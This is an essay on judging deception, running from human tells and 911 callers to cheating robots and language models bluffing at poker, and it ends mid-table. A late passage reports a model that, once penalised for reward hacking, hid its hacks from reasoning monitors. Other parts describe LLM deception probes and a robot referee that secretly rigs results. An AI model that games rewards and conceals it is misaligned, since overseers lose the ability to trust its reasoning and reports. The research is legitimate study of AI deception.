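In *Interpreting nonverbal cues to deception in real time*, King, Loy and colleagues (2020) measured how early a speaker's movements influence a listener. Participants saw two objects on a screen and heard a speaker say which one was hiding treasure. A video showed the speaker either fidgeting or sitting still. The researchers had told participants that speakers lied about half the time, and asked them to click on the object they thought hid the treasure.

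In the main experiment, the 20 participants included in the analysis chose the named object 81% of the time when the speaker sat still and 24% of the time when the speaker fidgeted. Eye tracking showed that participants began to favour the other object about 460 milliseconds after the speaker started to name the first one, and their mouse movements followed at about 570 milliseconds. Participants could learn nothing from the fidgeting, because the researchers had recorded the sound and the videos separately and then paired them.

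These times do not show how quickly suspicion forms, because the speaker began fidgeting before the sentence started and named the object at the end of it. Participants may already have decided to distrust the speaker and only needed to hear which object to avoid. The results do suggest that participants did not wait for the speaker to finish before weighing the evidence.

The design of the game may partly explain the size of the effect. Participants expected half the statements to be lies, and half the videos showed fidgeting, so fidgeting was an obvious way to sort the lies from the truths. In an earlier experiment with more varied movements, participants chose the named object 64.5% of the time when the speaker sat still and 41.5% when the speaker fidgeted. Trunk movements had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

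The weak effect of trunk movements suggests that not every movement arouses suspicion. But King and colleagues wonder whether a movement unrelated to lying, such as waving a hand overhead, would arouse just as much suspicion if it were the only behaviour available to judge. The raised arms in the 1992 experiments suggest that it might.

### What the cards make likely

Observers can also judge a claim by how likely it is to be true. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) studied a game in which a sender sees the truth and either reports it or lies. The receiver then accepts or challenges the report. In their model, the receiver considers how common each possible truth is and what a sender would report in each case.

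Suppose a player draws ten cards from a very large pack and claims that eight are red. Players with eight red cards always say so, and players with fewer falsely claim eight 5% of the time. If half the pack is red, about 4.4% of players have eight red cards and another 4.7% falsely claim to, so the claim is a lie 52% of the time. If 80% of the pack is red, the same claim is a lie only 5% of the time. An observer who wrongly thinks that half of this second pack is red will therefore challenge a claim that is nearly always true.

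In the experiments, people adjusted both their lies and their challenges to the odds. Senders also tailored their lies to what the receiver believed about the odds, even when they knew the receiver was wrong.

A careful bluffer in poker similarly chooses a bet that the opponent will believe. A player who has misread a card doesn't know there is anything to hide, so a bet that makes no sense for a strong hand may be better evidence of a mistake than of a good player's bluff. The lying game cannot test this, because its senders always know the truth.

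### Callers who sound wrong

Outside games, suspicion of unusual behaviour can have serious results. In *From Caller to Suspect* (2026), Bean, Wulff and colleagues studied how listeners judge people who call 911, the American emergency number, to report violence. In their first three studies, 1,567 members of the public and 298 police officers listened to a real or acted call reporting a shooting. When asked for their first impressions, 77% to 85% of listeners in each study mentioned the caller's emotion or lack of it.

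| How the caller seemed to the listener | Correlation with suspicion |
| --- | --- |
| Urgent on the victim's behalf | −0.61 |
| Emotional | −0.48 |
| Trying to make a good impression | 0.43 |
| Holding back information | 0.56 |

Listeners were suspicious mostly of behaviours they had not expected from a caller. A fourth study, using 88 real calls, gave similar results for these four behaviours.

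Some of these correlations partly reflect how the researchers worded their questions. The suspicion questionnaire asked whether the caller was hiding something and how normally the caller was acting, so it overlapped with the ratings of withholding information and violating expectations. Listeners who already distrusted a caller may also have rated everything else about the call more harshly. A related experiment by Salerno and colleagues gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Actors performed the same script with low, moderate or high emotion, and police officers were most suspicious of the callers who showed the least emotion.

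Real suspects have aroused suspicion by showing too little emotion and by showing too much. Bean and colleagues describe two who were innocent. A detective thought Marty Tankleff was "too calm" after his parents were killed, while police thought Jeffrey Deskovic was "overly distraught" about the murder of a classmate.

A caller may give a confused account because they are hiding something or because they are too shaken to explain what happened, and the listener cannot tell which from the confusion alone.

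### How suspicion feeds itself

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret unclear evidence as support for it. When Thomas Perez phoned 911 about his father, the dispatcher felt that "something was off". Perez later falsely confessed to killing his father, who turned up alive within days. Officers still kept looking for another possible victim or crime because of how Perez had behaved on the call. Bean and colleagues' experiments cover only the first suspicion, so the evidence here about what happens afterwards comes from cases like this one and from other research.

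Suspicion can change how people interpret a behaviour. Listeners expect an innocent caller to sound frightened, but a widely used interrogation manual treats nervousness in a suspect as a sign of guilt. Someone whose fear seems honest on the phone may therefore seem guilty when they sound just as frightened in the interview room.

An accusation can also make an honest person nervous, and the accuser may then mistake the nervousness for guilt, as Vrij and Fisher (2020) point out in *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*. They describe an experiment on a ferry in which some passengers smuggled an object. Two people working for the researchers approached each passenger, pretending to look for someone. The smugglers later reported feeling more nervous than the other passengers did, but on video they looked less nervous, perhaps because they were trying harder to hide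 it. Observers who watched the videos were right only 39% of the time.

In poker, an opponent who stares at a bettor and asks about their hand may cause the discomfort the opponent is looking for. Suppose the opponent puts the chance of a bluff at 50%, then sees the bettor swallow, touch their chips and look down. If each sign is equally common with bluffs and strong hands, the estimate should stay at 50%. If the opponent treats each sign as twice as common with bluffs, the odds of a bluff rise to 8 to 1, or 89%.

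An observer can catch this error by asking what would have counted as evidence of a strong hand. If looking down makes a bluff more likely, not looking down must make one less likely. An opponent who also finds a steady gaze suspicious, thinking the bettor must be faking it, will suspect a bluff wherever the bettor looks.

A showdown sometimes corrects an opponent who wrongly believes that a player usually bluffs. But if the player shows two twos for a full house, the opponent can decide that the player usually bluffs and happened to have a hand this time. If the player shows A♣ 3♣, the opponent will count it as another bluff, even if the player misread the three as a four.

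### Comparing players with themselves

Observers can avoid some of these errors by comparing a player's behaviour with that player's usual behaviour, or baseline. In the worldwide survey, 10% to 15% of respondents said that one has to know a person to tell whether they are lying, and a similar share mentioned changes in the person's behaviour.

A baseline corrects for stable differences between people, so an observer doesn't take a shy player who looks down during every bet to be bluffing every time. Knowing the baseline can also make a weak cue more informative. Suppose half of all bets are bluffs, and bluffing makes players look away for an extra two seconds a minute. If the time spent looking away varies between players with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, d is 0.2, and an observer using gaze alone would guess right about 54% of the time. If one player's time varies from hand to hand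 with a standard deviation of only 4 seconds, d for that player is 0.5, and an observer who knows the player's baseline would guess right about 60% of the time.

Familiarity seems to help a little, as it did for the judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis who had seen the speaker before. Comadena, in *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, found that intimates, including spouses, were generally better than friends at detecting each other's deceptions. But a spouse knows much more than how their partner normally behaves, including what the partner is likely to lie about. Vrij and Fisher think each liar may show different signs, but that finding each person's pattern would be difficult.

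The baseline also has to come from similar situations. Suppose a player's hands tremble during 10% of bets in small pots, but in large pots they tremble during 40% of bluffs and 40% of bets with a strong hand. An opponent who has mostly watched small pots will notice trembling in a large one and be right that something has changed. But the likelihood ratio is 1, so the trembling doesn't help the opponent tell whether this is a bluff. The opponent needs to compare the same player's large bluffs with their large value bets, and may have seen very few of either.

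Even a good comparison with a player's usual behaviour would miss mistakes, because a player who has misread a card may still behave as they usually do with a strong hand. A departure from that baseline could also come from tiredness, a distracting message or discovering that someone is watching.

To learn how a player behaves when mistaken, the opponent would need to see examples of that player's mistakes and recognise them as mistakes. If 20 in every 1,000 revealed bets are mistakes, and 65 bets are revealed in every 2,600 hands, collecting 20 examples would take about 40,000 hands.

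## Robots: cheating, bluffing or malfunctioning

When a machine behaves oddly, a fault is one of the first things people suspect, whereas they rarely think of a human opponent as broken. This makes robots useful for studying when people take a strange act as deliberate. In most experiments of this kind, the robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. Cheating, unlike bluffing, breaks the rules, but in both cases an observer has to decide whether the player meant to do it.

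### A changed hand and a false announcement

In an experiment by Short and colleagues (2010), people played against a robot that either played fairly, announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its hand to a winning one. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people spoke more to the robot when it cheated, and most when it changed its hand. Short and colleagues took this as a sign that people saw the robot as an agent, something that acts on its own intentions. *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck, 2016) reports that people tended to treat the changed hand as intentional and the false announcement as a malfunction.

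Of the two, the false announcement is closer to a bluff because it misstates who is ahead. But both hands were in plain view, so nobody could have believed it, which makes it look more like a malfunction. A robot with a poor camera might easily mistake a player's paper for scissors. Sandoval and colleagues' robot was so bad at recognising hands that players had to hold up printed cards.

It is harder to imagine a fault that moves a robot's fingers from rock to scissors just after the other player has shown paper. If a fault changed the robot's hand at random, one change in six would turn a loss into a win and so look like cheating, because the robot loses a third of rounds and half of the changes after a loss produce a win (the other half produce a tie). A player who starts out thinking a fault is ten times as likely as a cheating program should still favour a fault by 10 to 6 after one such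 change, but should favour cheating by 36 to 10 after two.

A camera that misreads hands at random would also produce a false claim of victory one time in six, so the calculation can't explain why people judged the two cheats differently. They probably thought misreading a hand was a much more common fault than changing one.

### Cheating to win and cheating to lose

Litoiu and colleagues (2015) had a robot cheat by changing its hand to turn a loss into a win, a win into a loss, or either one into a tie. According to Yasuda and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any of the other three conditions.

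A random fault would turn wins into losses as often as losses into wins. So if a robot repeatedly changes the result in the same direction, its behaviour is systematic rather than random, whether it makes itself lose or win. People seem to have considered whether the robot had a reason to change the result, as well as whether it could have done so by accident. That is sensible up to a point, because a program that cheats to win is easier to imagine than one that cheats to lose.

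Litoiu and colleagues suggest that people have a "cheating detector" that evolved to protect them from exploitation. Yasuda and colleagues mention a simpler possibility called negativity bias. People may look for someone to blame when things go badly for them, and only the robot that cheated to win made them lose.

An experiment with bystanders gives some evidence against that simpler explanation. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, showed people videos of the board game Battleship, in which players call out shots at ships they cannot see. A player called Kevin, who was a man in some videos and a robot in others, either played honestly or moved a ship to avoid a hit and called the shot a miss. The analysis covered 179 viewers, who had nothing to lose whoever won.

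| Rating of Kevin, from 1 to 7 | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |

Cheating made both the human and the robot seem more intentional. It raised the human's rating about twice as much as the robot's, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Viewers may have given the robot some benefit of the doubt. Ullman and colleagues also suspect that the question about intentionality confused people. Honest players also scored about 5, which is reasonable because playing by the rules is deliberate too.

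### Cheating, cursing and insulting

Cheating might make a robot seem like an agent only because it breaks a social rule. People wonder what a litterer was thinking, whereas custom is enough to explain why someone puts rubbish in a bin. If so, other kinds of rudeness should have the same effect as cheating.

Yasuda and colleagues had 80 people, in four groups of 20, each play 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. The robot behaved normally for ten rounds. The first two times it lost after that, it changed its hand to win, swore, told the participant "you still suck at this game", or said that it needed to stretch its hand, depending on the group.

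| What the robot did | Share of the participant's words spoken in those two rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Cheated | 35.5% |
| Insulted the participant | 15.1% |
| Swore | 10.1% |
| Stretched its hand | 6.5% |

If someone talked equally in every round, any two rounds would contain about 7% of their words, so the stretching had no visible effect. People reacted emotionally to all three kinds of bad behaviour. The swearing and insults mostly amused them, while the cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise.

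After the game, participants described the robot in writing, and coders who did not know what the robot had done judged whether each description treated it as an agent. Only the cheating group treated it as an agent significantly more often than the stretching group did. One participant felt that the robot "was being tricky".

This is weaker support for a special effect of cheating than it seems. The cheating group did not differ significantly from the swearing or insulting groups either, and with 20 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of rudeness. The robot also repeated the same curse or insult each time, which may have made it seem more mechanical. Cheating was also the only one of the three offences that involved movement. Short and colleagues' results suggest that people read more intention into what a robot does with its hand than into what it says,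 so a false announcement might have had no more effect than an insult.

### A robot that loses on purpose

Sandoval and colleagues' robot cheated in the participant's favour. Sixty people played 20 rounds for 50 cents a win. For half of them, in every fourth round, the robot tried to lose by changing its hand, while saying either "Enjoy the extra money" or "I need your help later". After the game, it asked for help with a dull task, describing pictures on cards.

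Only three participants mentioned the robot's odd behaviour when the experimenter interviewed them, and all three called it strange or a malfunction. The abstract reports this as three out of sixty, but only 30 people had played against the bribing robot, so the rate was one in ten. In an anonymous questionnaire, 11 of the 30 mentioned the changed hands. Five were confused, two thought the robot was being kind, two were disappointed and two felt they should return the favour. "I don't understand why the robot cheats to let me win," one wrote. Nobody connected the extra wins with the later request.

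The interviews probably understate how many people noticed, because participants who had won extra money had a reason to keep quiet. Calling the robot's behaviour a malfunction also let them keep the money without appearing to have accepted a bribe. Sandoval and colleagues raise both possibilities, but the experiment can't distinguish either from honest puzzlement.

The bribe did not work. People described an average of about 5.5 pictures for the bribing robot and 10.1 for the honest one. Nearly all of that difference came from the groups in which the robot had spoken directly about needing help, where the averages were 3.7 for the bribing robot and 13 for the honest one. In the other groups, people described about seven pictures whether or not the robot had bribed them. Perhaps some participants suspected a bargain when the robot gave away a round and mentioned a favour at the same time,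 even though they never said so.

In *Too good to be true* (2024), a robot or a person offered people a cookie, sometimes with $2 as well. Adding the money made people think it more likely that the robot had hidden reasons, with an effect size of 0.78, and they were even more suspicious of a human who offered the money. Such an offer is unlikely to be an accident, so people naturally wonder what the giver wants in return, whereas a robot's hand that changes from rock to scissors could just have a broken motor.

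### Judging an act by who gains from it

These results fit the rule that observers infer intention when an act benefits whoever did it and fits a goal they can easily imagine, such as winning. When the act has no obvious benefit, observers are more inclined to put it down to a fault. The rule also fits the surprised observers in the previous section, since attributing a goal is one way to make sense of unexpected behaviour.

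The rule fails when a fault happens to be profitable. If a loose wire turns a robot's rock into scissors at the right moment, the robot looks like a cheat. The same can happen at a card table. If Moneymaker had mistaken the seven of hearts for a spade, Farha's fold would still have won him the pot, and nearly everyone would have taken his bet for a bluff. If Farha had called, the same misreading would have looked like a blunder. The result affects how deliberate the bet seems, even though it comes after the player's decision.

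It also fails when a deception requires an early loss. A pool hustler loses the first games so that the opponent will raise the stakes. A poker player may deliberately get caught bluffing in a small pot, hoping to get called later with a strong hand. An observer who looks only at the current hand will see a bad player. The bribing robot gave up rounds in the same way, and people who described it as broken missed the plan.

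Sometimes a robot's false verdict benefits someone the players aren't thinking about. *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* (2011) describes a robot that declared the winner of each round and secretly evened out the players' winnings, which was meant to keep them playing longer and with more interest. The robot wasn't competing, so a player who noticed a wrong verdict would have had little reason to suspect anything but a mistake.

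Researchers planned the robots' behaviour in all these experiments, and a person in another room operated Yasuda and colleagues' robot by computer. For the robot that people accused of rigging the game, the answer that fitted best was that someone had told it to do this, since the experimenters had decided how it would behave. It was neither broken nor trying to win.

If goals are defined broadly, a machine can be said to deceive someone without having conscious wishes. Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud (2008), in *Facial Deception in Humans and ECAs*, count anything that regulates behaviour towards some state as a goal, including the biological function of a chameleon's camouflage. On their definition, a deceiver must have a goal of keeping someone from the truth and must also keep that goal hidden. Ptolemy was wrong to put the Earth at the centre of the universe, but he believed it and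 so deceived nobody. Likewise, a robot whose camera misreads a hand deceives nobody, but one programmed to misreport the result could be deceiving, even though its announcement sounds the same.

### A virtual player with a false smile

Programmers can also give an artificial player tells. Rehm and André (2005), in *From Chatterbots to Natural Interaction*, built a dice game for two people and Greta, an animated woman projected onto a screen at the end of the table. The players took turns rolling dice under a cup. As in Liar's Dice, each announced roll had to beat the last, so players often had to lie.

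When Greta lied, she might smile while her simulated emotion was worry. Some of the worry then showed through the smile, or one side of her mouth rose further than the other. Rehm and André made 32 such expressions by combining different amounts of masking and asymmetry. How well Greta hid a lie depended on her simulated emotions and on how likely her own announcement and the previous player's were to be true.

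Twenty-four students played in pairs against Greta, with five euros for the winner. The researchers measured where the students looked and how they talked. The students looked at Greta for longer when she spoke to them than they looked at a human speaker, which would be rude between people. In 62% of the remarks that referred to her with a pronoun, they talked about her rather than to her. These results don't show whether anyone used her smile to catch a lie.

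The students looked away from the next player in more than 90% of their lies, whether that player was human or Greta, who could not read their faces. This seems to contradict the experiments that found almost no link between gaze and lying. But Rehm and André don't report how often the students looked away when making true announcements, and a player who has to check the dice and think of a number may look down whether or not they are lying.

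*Catch Me If You Can* (2005), a related paper by the same researchers, examined whether facial signs of lying make such a character more human or just less appealing. It tested these signs in the dice game and with a talking head that presented films. In *Simulating Deceptive Cues of Joy in Humanoid Robots* (2014), Endrass, Haering and colleagues, including André, report that even subtle signs of deception could worsen people's impression of the character.

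People can dislike an expression without knowing what is wrong with it. Endrass and colleagues showed 96 people videos of a robot's face making seven different smiles and asked how happy it seemed. Two of the three lopsided smiles looked less happy than a full, symmetrical one. A smile without movement around the eyes looked just as happy as the full smile, as did smiles mixed with anger or surprise. Viewers seem to have looked mainly at the mouth. The researchers did not ask whether the robot seemed to be lying, and a lopsided smile on a robot could also suggest a faulty motor.

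### Robots that leak on purpose

*RoboLeaks*, a 2025 proposal by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, would use such signs to make robots more open about their lies. In the planned experiment, a robot helps a student with Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden sequence of colours. In two versions, the robot sometimes praises a poor guess. It does so calmly in one version. In the other, its eyes widen, it blinks 50% more often, its voice rises slightly, and it hesitates and repeats words. In a third version, the robot gives only accurate feedback.

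Esposito and colleagues expect the nervous robot to seem more human and to lose less trust than the calm liar, but they have no results yet. They also say nobody has given robots involuntary-looking signs of deception before, though Endrass and colleagues' lopsided smiles come close.

If students recognise the stammering and blinking as signs that the robot is lying, they will know that the praise is false, and it may stop encouraging them. If they don't, the robot is no more open than the calm one. Students may also think that the robot is faulty, so the experiment would be more useful if it included a direct question about this.

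A designed leak could still be far more reliable than any human tell, because a programmer can make a sign appear with every lie and never with the truth. That might suit a teaching robot, but a poker robot with such a sign could never bluff successfully against an opponent who knew it. A programmer who wanted the robot to win would leave the sign out or have the robot show it with strong hands.

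### Whose eyes are they?

People may read more into a gaze if they think a person is behind it. Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, with 160 participants, 125 of whom they included in the analysis. Participants watched an animated figure look at some blocks and decided whether it was asking for one or just inspecting them. The researchers told participants that the eye movements came from human data in one half of the experiment and from an AI in the other, but the figure behaved the same way in both.

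| What the figure did | Read as a request, "human" gaze | Read as a request, "AI" gaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither of the signals below | 39.5% | 41.2% |
| Looked twice at the same block | 61.4% | 59.9% |
| Made eye contact | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| Did both | 97.3% | 98.3% |

In the two ambiguous cases, where the figure gave only one of the signals, participants saw a request slightly more often when they believed the gaze was human. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but the gaps were only 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points. Neither gap was significant alone, and the pattern was not significant in either half of the experiment analysed separately. Eye contact mattered far more than belief about the source of the gaze, raising the average from 51% to 87%.

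That could be a problem for anyone playing cards against a robot, because a robot's program controls where it looks. The robot may look down because the program moves its eyes at random intervals, or because the camera has lost track of a face. Greta's gaze followed a model of who was talking to whom, so a player could have learned nothing about her dice from her eyes. Her smile, however, depended partly on whether she was lying. The students could only have found out which of the two to watch by comparing her face with the dice over many turns.

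## Language models at the card table

Someone who sees a robot change its hand can only guess whether the change was deliberate. A language model, however, can write down its reasons for every move, which human card players almost never do during play. Researchers have used this written reasoning to look for deliberate deception in poker and in a simpler card game called Bluff.

### Reading the reasons for a bet

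Singla and colleagues had seven models play 1,000 hands of no-limit hold'em for their Poker Arena study, published in June 2026. Each model had to send two or three sentences of strategic analysis with every action. The instructions said that this reasoning was private and that opponents would see only the bets.

To separate deliberate bluffs from accidental ones, which the bets alone could not do, the researchers used a test with two steps:

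1. A program picks out every bet, raise or all-in after the flop by a player whose equity is below 35%. Equity is the chance of winning the pot, which the program estimates by dealing out the remaining cards 1,000 times.
2. A judge, OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 mini, reads the player's sentences together with the cards, the bet and the equity. It then decides whether the player showed awareness that the hand was weak.

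If the judge says yes, the bet counts as an intentional bluff. This test can catch mistakes that would look like bluffs in a betting record. A model that misread the seven of hearts as a spade would probably write that it was betting a king-high flush, and the judge would find no awareness that the hand was weak.

The 35% limit is less satisfactory. With four players left in a hand, the average equity is 25%, so some better-than-average hands fall below the limit. A player who needs one more heart for a flush after the flop will get it about 35% of the time, and may be happy to bet whether or not anyone folds.

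The choice of judge is also a problem. Singla and colleagues say they took the judge from a model family with no member in the tournament, but in their appendix they name GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.4 was one of the seven players.

### Grok's six bluffs

Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, had the highest bluffing score, 0.83 out of 1. The score has four parts.

| Part of the score | Weight | Grok's result | Points |
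| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluffs after which every opponent folded | 0.40 | 4 of 6 | 0.267 |
| Bluffs the judge called intentional | 0.25 | 6 of 6 | 0.250 |
| Bluffs made when the shared cards were "favourable" | 0.20 | 5 of 6 | 0.167 |
| Weak calls compared with bluffs | 0.15 | 0.955 | 0.143 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.827 |

For the last part, the researchers took the share of Grok's calls made with under 35% equity (10.5%), halved it, and divided the result by the share of its bets and raises that were bluffs (5.5%).

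The score is based on only six bluffs, although Singla and colleagues ask for at least 20 for full confidence in a result. Six intentional bluffs out of six are compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, and four successes out of six with a rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

Intention also counts for only a quarter of the score. If the judge had called all six bluffs accidental, Grok would still have scored 0.58. Yet the researchers say scores below 0.40 typically mean a model rarely bluffs or bluffs only by accident.

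The third part does little to identify well-chosen bluffs. The shared cards count as favourable if they include an ace, king or queen, three cards of one suit, or a pair, or if every card is a nine or lower. About 83% of all flops meet at least one of these conditions, so a player who bluffed at random would also have favourable cards about five times out of six. The fourth part penalises bluffing. If bluffs had made up 11% of Grok's bets and raises instead of 5.5%, with everything else the same, its score would have fallen to about 0.76.

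The 0.83 is weak evidence that Grok bluffs well. The judge's finding that all six explanations showed awareness of weakness is more useful.

### What awareness of weakness leaves out

One hand that Singla and colleagues print looks like a textbook bluff. Grok held A♥ 8♣ on a flop of 2♦ 10♦ 3♠. It described its hand as "air", poker slang for a worthless hand, and bet 40. DeepSeek V3.1 called with K♣ J♣. The turn was the 2♣, and Grok bet another 105 because, it wrote, "nits [overcautious players] fold to repeated aggression". DeepSeek folded.

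Grok's sentences describe the hand as weak, present a fold as the goal and give a reason to expect one. But Grok had the better hand, because an ace beats a king when neither player's own cards make a pair. If both players had checked to the end, Grok would have won about 86% of the time. Even against a random hand, its equity was above 50%. The researchers say this hand contributed to Grok's bluffing score, which is hard to reconcile with their 35% limit.

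The hand shows that a player's awareness of weakness is a belief that can be wrong. A player who mistakes a good hand for a worthless one can intend a bluff, and a player who makes the opposite mistake can intend a value bet.

A player can also know that a hand is weak without wanting to mislead. Suppose a model writes, "I only have a pair of fours, but this opponent calls with anything." It is betting for value and aiming for a call, but the judge would probably label this an intentional bluff if the equity was below 35%. Asking whether the player wanted a fold or a call would help, although some players are content with either. Before the flop in another hand, the model Claude Opus 4.6 raised with A♥ Q♥ and wrote that the raise would be "profitable either way", whether Grok folded or went all-in.

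The judge does not assess whether a bluff is sound. Grok's last bet risked 105 to win 155, so if its hand had no chance of winning when called, the bet would have needed to work about 40% of the time to break even. Grok explained why the bet might work, but a model can give an equally clear explanation for a bad bluff.

Researchers can also misjudge a bet after reading the player's reasons and seeing all the cards. In a hand reported by Singla and colleagues, Kimi K2, the model that lost the most chips, held J♥ Q♥ when the shared cards were 4♥ 2♥ 9♦ 6♥. Its two hearts and the three on the table make a queen-high flush. Kimi wrote that it had this flush and bet 180 for value. Singla and colleagues say that it misread its hand and still needed another heart. If they printed the cards correctly, the researchers misread the hand.

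They also accuse Kimi of inventing the ace and king of hearts. Kimi had mentioned them as cards an opponent might hold, a sensible worry for a player with a queen-high flush.

The researchers already use a program to compare the type of hand a model claims to hold with the type it really holds, but for a different score. Running this check on the low-equity bets would be a better test for misread hands, because it could separate models that overrated their cards from those that knew they had nothing. Slips in carrying out a move are a smaller problem. Fewer than 2% of responses needed a backup method to recover the intended action, and if that failed too, the program checked or folded, so these failures could not create a false bluff.

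### A game in which every false claim is a lie

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses Bluff, a game with false claims instead of bets. Two players try to get rid of all their cards. On each turn, a player puts any number of cards face down and claims that they are all of a required rank. The opponent can pass or challenge. If a challenged claim is false, the player who made it picks up the pile; otherwise, the challenger does.

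A player who must claim fives but holds two fours, a seven, a nine and a jack cannot truthfully put down any cards. Putting down none is honest but brings the player no closer to winning. The instructions explain which plays are honest and which are lies, but they do not tell the model to lie.

Merrill and Srivastava wanted to find where in its reasoning a model becomes likely to make a false claim. They used four fairly small models that write long passages of reasoning before they act, averaging between 44 and 107 sentences in this game. The method works as follows:

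1. The model responds several times to the same position. The researchers keep one response that ends in a true claim and one that ends in a false claim.
2. They cut the reasoning off after a particular sentence and have the model continue from there 50 times.
3. They count how many of the 50 continuations end in a false claim.
4. They repeat this at other points in the reasoning, concentrating on the places where the rate changes most.

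Suppose the researchers keep the first 30 sentences, and 10 of the 50 continuations end in a false claim. When they also keep the 31st sentence, 30 of 50 do. The rate has risen from 20% to 60%, so the 31st sentence made a false claim much more likely. Merrill and Srivastava call a rise of more than 30 percentage points a commitment juncture. Chance alone would seldom produce such a large change between two sets of 50.

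| Model | Responses with a false claim that contain such a jump | Average position of the jump in the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 38.6% | 73% of the way through |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 44.4% | 67% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.1% | 55% |

So when a single sentence made the difference, it usually came in the second half of the reasoning. But most false claims had no such sentence. For those, the rate may have been high from the start or risen in smaller steps. These figures don't measure how often the models lie, because the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of true and false claims.

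They also asked paid online workers to read extracts from Bluff and four other settings, such as selling a used car with hidden faults. When the extract stopped just before the jump, the majority of workers predicted deception in 26% of cases and found the rest unclear. When it included the next sentence, they predicted deception in 79%. This figure can't be compared with the 54% accuracy that people average when judging speakers, because all the extracts came from responses that ended in deception. A worker who always predicted deception would have been right every time.

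The rule for labelling claims creates a more basic problem, because it can count a mistake as a lie. A claim in Bluff is labelled deceptive if any card played does not match the required rank, whatever the model thought it was playing. Models choose cards by their position in a list. Suppose a model has to claim fours, holds 4, 4, 7, 9 and jack, and wants to play both fours. If the game numbers the positions from zero and the model counts from one, it will play a four and the seven by mistake, and the researchers will label its claim deceptive.

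Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels do not capture intent. Their example comes from another setting, in which a guide directs someone through a maze and any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the guide is only bad at mazes. In Bluff, many of the false claims were probably deliberate, since words such as "lying" are common in the sentences where one of the models commits to a decision. Checking a sample of the reasoning for miscounted or misread cards would give an estimate of how many false claims were mistakes.

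### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

A model's written reasoning may leave out why it acted. The models in Poker Arena had little incentive to hide a bluff, because bluffing was allowed and opponents could not read their reasoning. But five of the seven could also reason at length before answering, and the judge saw only the two or three sentences they sent with the move. A model that did not mention its weak hand in those sentences may have considered it in the longer reasoning.

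Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does. In reward hacking, a model gets a good score in training without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report for Google that after a model was penalised for reward hacking that it openly discussed, it did more reward hacking that it did not mention.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the training run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks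 about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks, although the run was small and not part of any model that Google released.

If bluffing models failed to mention their weak hands at the same rates, a judge like the one in Poker Arena would find it much harder to identify mistakes. Suppose a model makes 110 bets with weak hands, of which 100 are bluffs and 10 come from misread cards. If the model doesn't mention its weakness in 11 of the bluffs, the judge finds 21 bets with no sign that the model knew its hand was weak, and 10 of them (48%) are mistakes. With 36 such bluffs, the judge finds 46 of these bets, and only 22% are mistakes.

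A judge could still recognise some misread hands, because the model would name a hand it did not have. That would stop working if the model learned to describe its cards falsely to cover its bluffs. Google's figures are evidence of a model leaving things out, not of it inventing false reasons.

Some models can also shape their reasoning on request. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the seven players in Poker Arena, does this better than any current model. According to Cheng, nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it did not yet exist. This does not mean that Gemini disguised its reasoning in Poker Arena, where nobody had asked it to.

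One alternative is to look inside the model. Merrill and Srivastava tested how well software could predict jumps towards deception in a setting it had not trained on. Software that used only the words of the model's reasoning performed close to chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.54, while software that combined several measurements of the model's internal activity reached 0.70 to 0.76.

The researchers also changed that activity directly. In each model, they selected at most 8.3% of the attention heads, the parts that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, and replaced their activity with activity from an honest continuation. In Bluff, this made the words of the deceptive sentence 45% to 75% less likely. Changing the same number of random heads had a smaller effect, at most 28%.

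These results show that the model's internal activity contains information about a claim before the model makes it, but not that this information is an intention to deceive. The researchers used the same labels for the internal activity as for the claims, and those labels treat a mistake in counting cards as a lie.

### Asking the model what it believes

Researchers can ask a model about its cards more easily than they can ask a person, because they can question another copy of the model in a separate conversation without interrupting the game or revealing anything to the opponents.

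*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses separate questions like this to distinguish lying from being wrong. A model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to lie about a fact. The researchers then ask it about the same fact three times without that pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent answer without pressure. If the model gives the same false answer throughout, that counts as a mistake. Evasive answers under pressure form a separate category.

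Poker would need a small change to this method. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has more than 1,500 examples in six categories, and it omits the questions about belief in one category because the prompt already contains the facts. A poker prompt also contains the player's cards, but a model can have the right cards in front of it and still misread them. The researchers would therefore have to ask what hand the model thinks it holds:

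| What the model says it holds | What it really holds | Most likely explanation of a large bet |
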